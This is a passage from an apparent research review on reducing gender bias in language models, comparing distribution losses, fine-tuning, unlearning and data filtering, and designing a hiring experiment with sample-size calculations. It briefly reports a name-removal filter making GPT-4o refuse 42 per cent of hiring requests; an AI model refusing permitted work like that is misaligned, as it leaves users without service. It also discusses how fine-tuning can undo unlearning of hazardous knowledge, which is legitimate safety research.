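where $p^*(a_i)$ is the desired share of outputs with attribute $a_i$, such as stories about a male nurse, and $p_\theta(a_i)$ is the model's own probability. The loss is zero when the two match. If the target is 50 per cent, it is about 0.02 whether the model is at 40 or 60, so training pushes the model back from either side.

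In their method, the model first produces a special token for "male" or "female", then writes text to match. They asked models about 39 occupations, 100 times each. The target was either equal numbers of men and women or the real shares in each occupation. The table shows the average error in percentage points for American occupations.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, equal | Llama-3.1-8B, real | Qwen2.5-7B, equal | Qwen2.5-7B, real |
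|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 13.1 | 30.6 | 13.0 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 50.0 | 14.7 | 50.0 | 17.7 |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions | 4.9 | 14.7 | 5.1 | 24.7 |
| Distribution loss | 9.1 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |

An error of 50 points means the model always chose the same sex for a given occupation, which is as far from equality as possible. The distribution loss matched the real shares best. For equal shares, ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples was slightly better, so a developer may not need the more complicated method.

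*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) uses a related loss that compares a model's predictions across groups, so the developer doesn't have to choose percentages. However, the loss penalises every difference between groups, including medical ones. The choice of target may not affect a model's other abilities much. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), a small model called DistilBERT averaged 0.79 on a set of language tasks both before training and after training towards equality, and 0.80 after training towards real-world shares.

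People will probably revise these targets, and Barez and colleagues warn that losses in general ability can accumulate with repeated unlearning. If each revision reduced a model's general ability by 1 per cent, ten would reduce it by nearly 10 per cent. They also suspect that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model harder to change. Researchers could test for both effects by revising one target ten times, unlearning each version in turn, and comparing the resulting model with one that unlearned only the final version.

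### Which data cause a bias?

Casper and colleagues want experiments on how realistic changes to training data affect what models can do. For a stereotype, which comes from thousands of documents, researchers could leave out whole kinds of text. If $G$ is a group of documents, such as all the fiction, and $\beta$ is a measure of bias, the group's effect is

$$\mathrm{effect}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta(A(D))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\beta(A(D\setminus G))\big]$$

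where $A(D)$ is a model trained on all the data and $A(D\setminus G)$ one trained without the group. With ten kinds of text and three runs of each version, this would take 33 small models.

If fiction turned out to cause most of a bias, that fiction would be a reasonable forget set. If every kind of text contributed a little, no forget set would work, and developers should aim directly for the desired outputs.

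*Confess What You Know* (2026) gives another reason to trace a behaviour before unlearning it. Unlearning leaves behind any memorised material missing from the forget set, and trying to unlearn text the model never saw damages its general ability without erasing anything.

### Other languages and other groups

Debiasing a model in one language can reduce its bias in others. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that fine-tuning on one dataset reduced bias on three benchmarks in nearly all cases, but made models less fluent in the language of the prompt. To test whether unlearning also transfers, researchers could make a model unlearn a bias in English, measure its hiring decisions in Japanese or Spanish, and compare the results with those from unlearning in all three languages. They should also leave some groups, such as older or disabled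 applicants, out of the forget set and check whether bias against them falls, stays the same or rises.

Hiring tests in other languages are practical. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. A filter that removed names caused GPT-4o to refuse 42 per cent of the requests.

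### A hiring study in full

No published experiment compares unlearning with data filtering on hiring decisions and then tests whether the gains survive fine-tuning. The following design, based on the evidence on bias, would do both with three models.

Researchers would train two models of about 7 billion parameters on the same public text, one with filtering and one without. For the filtered model, a classifier would find sentences that link a person's sex to an occupation, and the model would not learn to predict the words that reveal the sex, though it could still learn what surgeons do. Researchers would make a third model by applying BiasUnlearn to a copy of the unfiltered one. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* reports that this method also reduced bias when instruction-tuned models answered questions.

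The original model needs a clear bias, or there is nothing to unlearn. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Researchers should therefore run a pilot test first to check that the model is biased.

Each model would read job applications one at a time and decide whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The applications would come in pairs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The job adverts would describe the company and limit the number of interviews, because such details have exposed bias in models that looked fair without them.

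The next step would be to fine-tune all three models on ordinary office work, such as answering questions about holiday policy, with no hiring decisions in the data. The original needs the same fine-tuning, because fine-tuning alone can change a bias. *GRADIEND* (2025) combined its debiasing method with training on a task about what pronouns refer to. GPT-2 lost the benefit of debiasing when this training came afterward. In most other models, the training alone reduced bias, and debiasing added little.

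**The outcomes.** If a model invites only the man in $b$ of $n$ pairs and only the woman in $c$, its gap is $g=(b-c)/n$. The main outcome is how much more the unlearned model's gap changes during fine-tuning than the original's:

$$\Delta=\big(g_U^{\text{after}}-g_U^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(g_O^{\text{after}}-g_O^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Researchers would also record the gap for each occupation and the share of pairs in which the name changed the decision, $(b+c)/n$. They would add some clearly stronger and weaker applications to check that the model can still tell them apart.

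**The sample size.** Suppose the original favours men by 2 points and unlearning removes the gap. If half of it returns, $\Delta$ is 1 point, or 0.01. Each pair counts as 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of about $q$, the share of pairs in which the name matters. In Gao and colleagues' race test of GPT-3.5-turbo, $q$ was 0.058. Since $\Delta$ combines four gaps, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires

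$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times4q}{\Delta^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.232}{0.01^2}\approx18{,}200\text{ pairs}$$

This treats the four measurements as independent. Using the same pairs for every model would probably reduce the number needed.

A claim that no meaningful gap remains requires a stricter test. To show that the gap is within half a point of zero, researchers need about 19,900 pairs. They need more if they send several pairs to each advert, because decisions about the same job may be similar. With ten pairs per advert and an assumed correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by 45 per cent, to about 29,000 pairs spread across 2,900 adverts.

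More pairs would not remove the random variation between training runs, so the researchers should repeat the unlearning and the fine-tuning with five random seeds. That gives 22 versions and about 1.3 million short decisions, which is manageable for a model of this size. Training the original and filtered models would take far more compute, so each would be trained only once. A difference between them could therefore still be due to chance, and researchers should repeat that comparison with several smaller models.

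**The possible results.** The table gives hypothetical gaps before and after fine-tuning, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour men.

| Original | Unlearned | Filtered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | Unlearning lasts and is much cheaper than filtering |
| 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.1 → 1.8 | 0.2 → 0.3 | Unlearning only suppressed the bias, and filtering is better |
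| 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.1 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 1.9 | Neither helps for long, so employers should correct the finished tool |
| 2.0 → 2.0 | −1.6 → −1.5 | 0.2 → 0.3 | Unlearning reversed the bias |
| 2.0 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | Ordinary fine-tuning is enough |

A result with a small gap would still count against unlearning if the model could no longer tell which applications were stronger, or if opposite biases in different occupations cancelled out.

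### Do people's decisions change?

A fairer model does not necessarily make an employer fairer, because recruiters can overrule it. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about courts, where a magistrate may consult a model's risk score but still decides whether to grant bail.

To measure the effect on people, researchers could randomly assign recruiters to see recommendations from the original or the unlearned model, and record whom they invite to interview. The applications should be fictional, because it would be unethical to assess real applicants with a model known to be biased. Real hiring data could come from audits. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Comparing audits from before and after an employer changes models would give weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because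 the applicants and jobs may also change.

Effects on political beliefs are harder to study. Researchers could randomly give volunteers one of two versions of a chatbot for the month before a vote, then ask them factual questions and measure their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of one point would take about 9,800 people in each group. People also talk to each other, so the chatbot could affect the comparison group too. Assigning whole towns to one version would reduce this problem but require many towns. No such trial could measure a gradual loss of trust over several elections.

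### The case for putting effort elsewhere

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will improve much soon. They argue that people who ask for unlearning often care mainly about what a model produces, so research meant to influence policy should perhaps focus on suppressing outputs. Researchers should also test the whole system, including its filters, against the requirements of a particular law.

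They compare generative AI to the personal computer. Nobody has built a computer that can run every program except harmful ones, and they don't expect anyone to build a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing. Judges and regulators should therefore ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, rather than demand perfect results.

Their argument is strong for an employer's hiring tool, because the employer controls the whole system and has a reason to keep the safeguards on. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* also supports an alternative to unlearning. It found that instructions to avoid bias failed in realistic hiring tasks, but neutralising the activation directions associated with race and gender reduced bias in every setting tested. The neutralising happens while the model runs, so an employer could apply it after any fine-tuning.

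The argument is weaker for hazardous knowledge in open-weight models because, as Bogen and colleagues acknowledge, whoever deploys such a model has to add the filters. Someone who wants to make a weapon won't add them. Legal expectations about reasonable steps may influence what a developer does before release, but they cannot restrain an anonymous user afterwards.

Tests by independent teams, free to choose their own attacks, could decide the technical part of this dispute. Bogen and colleagues would be wrong if an unlearned model took as much data and computation to restore as a filtered one and lost only a point or two of general ability. They would be right if new methods kept failing within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, as earlier ones have.

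For bias, researchers could add a fourth model to the hiring study, the original with its activations corrected while it runs. If the correction closes the gap as well as unlearning does and still works after fine-tuning, employers have little reason to use unlearning. If it fails on new jobs or languages where the unlearned model stays fair, unlearning is worth the extra work.
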